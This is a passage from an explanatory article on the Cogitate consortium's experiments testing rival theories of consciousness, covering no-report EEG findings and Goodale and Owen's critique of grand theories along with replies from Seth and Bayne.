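Cogitate's other experiment compared seen with unseen pictures, which the first one did not. According to the conference abstract *Two stages of processing for visual awareness*, participants played an engaging video game while faces and objects occasionally appeared in the background. On a third of the trials, the game paused 500 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and participants said whether they had just seen something. The researchers trained a program on these trials to tell seen from unseen pictures, then used it to label the remaining two thirds, which required no report.

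In February 2026 Dehaene described the experiment's first EEG results, which the team had not yet published. The VAN began about 200 milliseconds after a picture that people saw. From about 350 milliseconds there was a positive wave at the back of the head and a negative one over its front and centre. The P3b appeared only after the question. This agrees with Pitts's earlier experiments and is easier to interpret, because people reported on individual trials but did not have to respond while the brain was first processing the picture.

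These results do not yet favour either theory. Supporters of integrated information theory could take the earlier wave as the sign of experience, and the Paris group could take the later one as ignition, since it seems to include a frontal component. On the trials without a report, the comparison also relies on the program correctly inferring what people saw, but a program trained on reported trials may have learned to recognize attention or expectation instead. The consortium planned fMRI for this experiment, which could show whether the prefrontal cortex carries the content of seen pictures but not unseen ones.

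### Are grand theories worth testing?

Supporters of both theories stood by them after the first experiment. Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen, neuroscientists at the Western Institute for Neuroscience in Ontario, see this as a sign that something is wrong with theories of this kind. Highfield (2026), in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, summarizes their paper "Have Grand Theories of Consciousness Earned Their Keep?", which appeared in *Neuron* in October 2026. They argue that such theories are often "too vague, too flexible, or too metaphysical to fail decisively", so supporters can explain away a negative result as a problem of implementation. They think careful experiments on practical questions have done more for the field.

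Their example is Owen's own work, whose results no grand theory had predicted. About twenty years ago, his team asked a patient in a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis or walking around her home, and her brain responded as healthy people's brains do. Later studies used the method to get yes-or-no answers from some patients.

The replies from both camps fit part of Goodale and Owen's charge. After the results, one side proposed that the missing synchrony might occur at a different frequency, and the other said that the response missing at the end of a picture had been a minor prediction. Goodale and Owen are not neutral about integrated information theory, since both had signed *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*, a 2025 comment that called it unscientific. But their argument does not depend on which theory is worse.

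The tennis experiment is less free of theory than they suggest, because it assumes that someone who follows an instruction to imagine something must be conscious. And the collaboration did produce specific failed predictions, which vaguer disputes had not. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, thinks the exercise was worthwhile because it brought the theories into sharper focus. For example, Dehaene's explanation for the missing response could have remained an excuse, but Lepauvre's team turned it into a registered prediction that a picture's disappearance would cause no delay, which was partly wrong.

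Testing theories in pairs will be slow because there are so many. In Monash Lens' *How does consciousness work?*, the philosopher Tim Bayne notes that his 2022 review with Seth listed 22 theories based on the biology of the brain, and that Robert Kuhn, using a broader definition, counted more than 200 in 2024. Some of these share predictions with the two that Cogitate tested. For example, Cogitate's failure to find an orientation code in the prefrontal cortex also counts against some higher-order theories, which hold that a mental state becomes conscious when the brain represents that state to itself. It counts against versions in which the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of visual experience, but not against versions in which the prefrontal cortex only makes content in the visual areas conscious.
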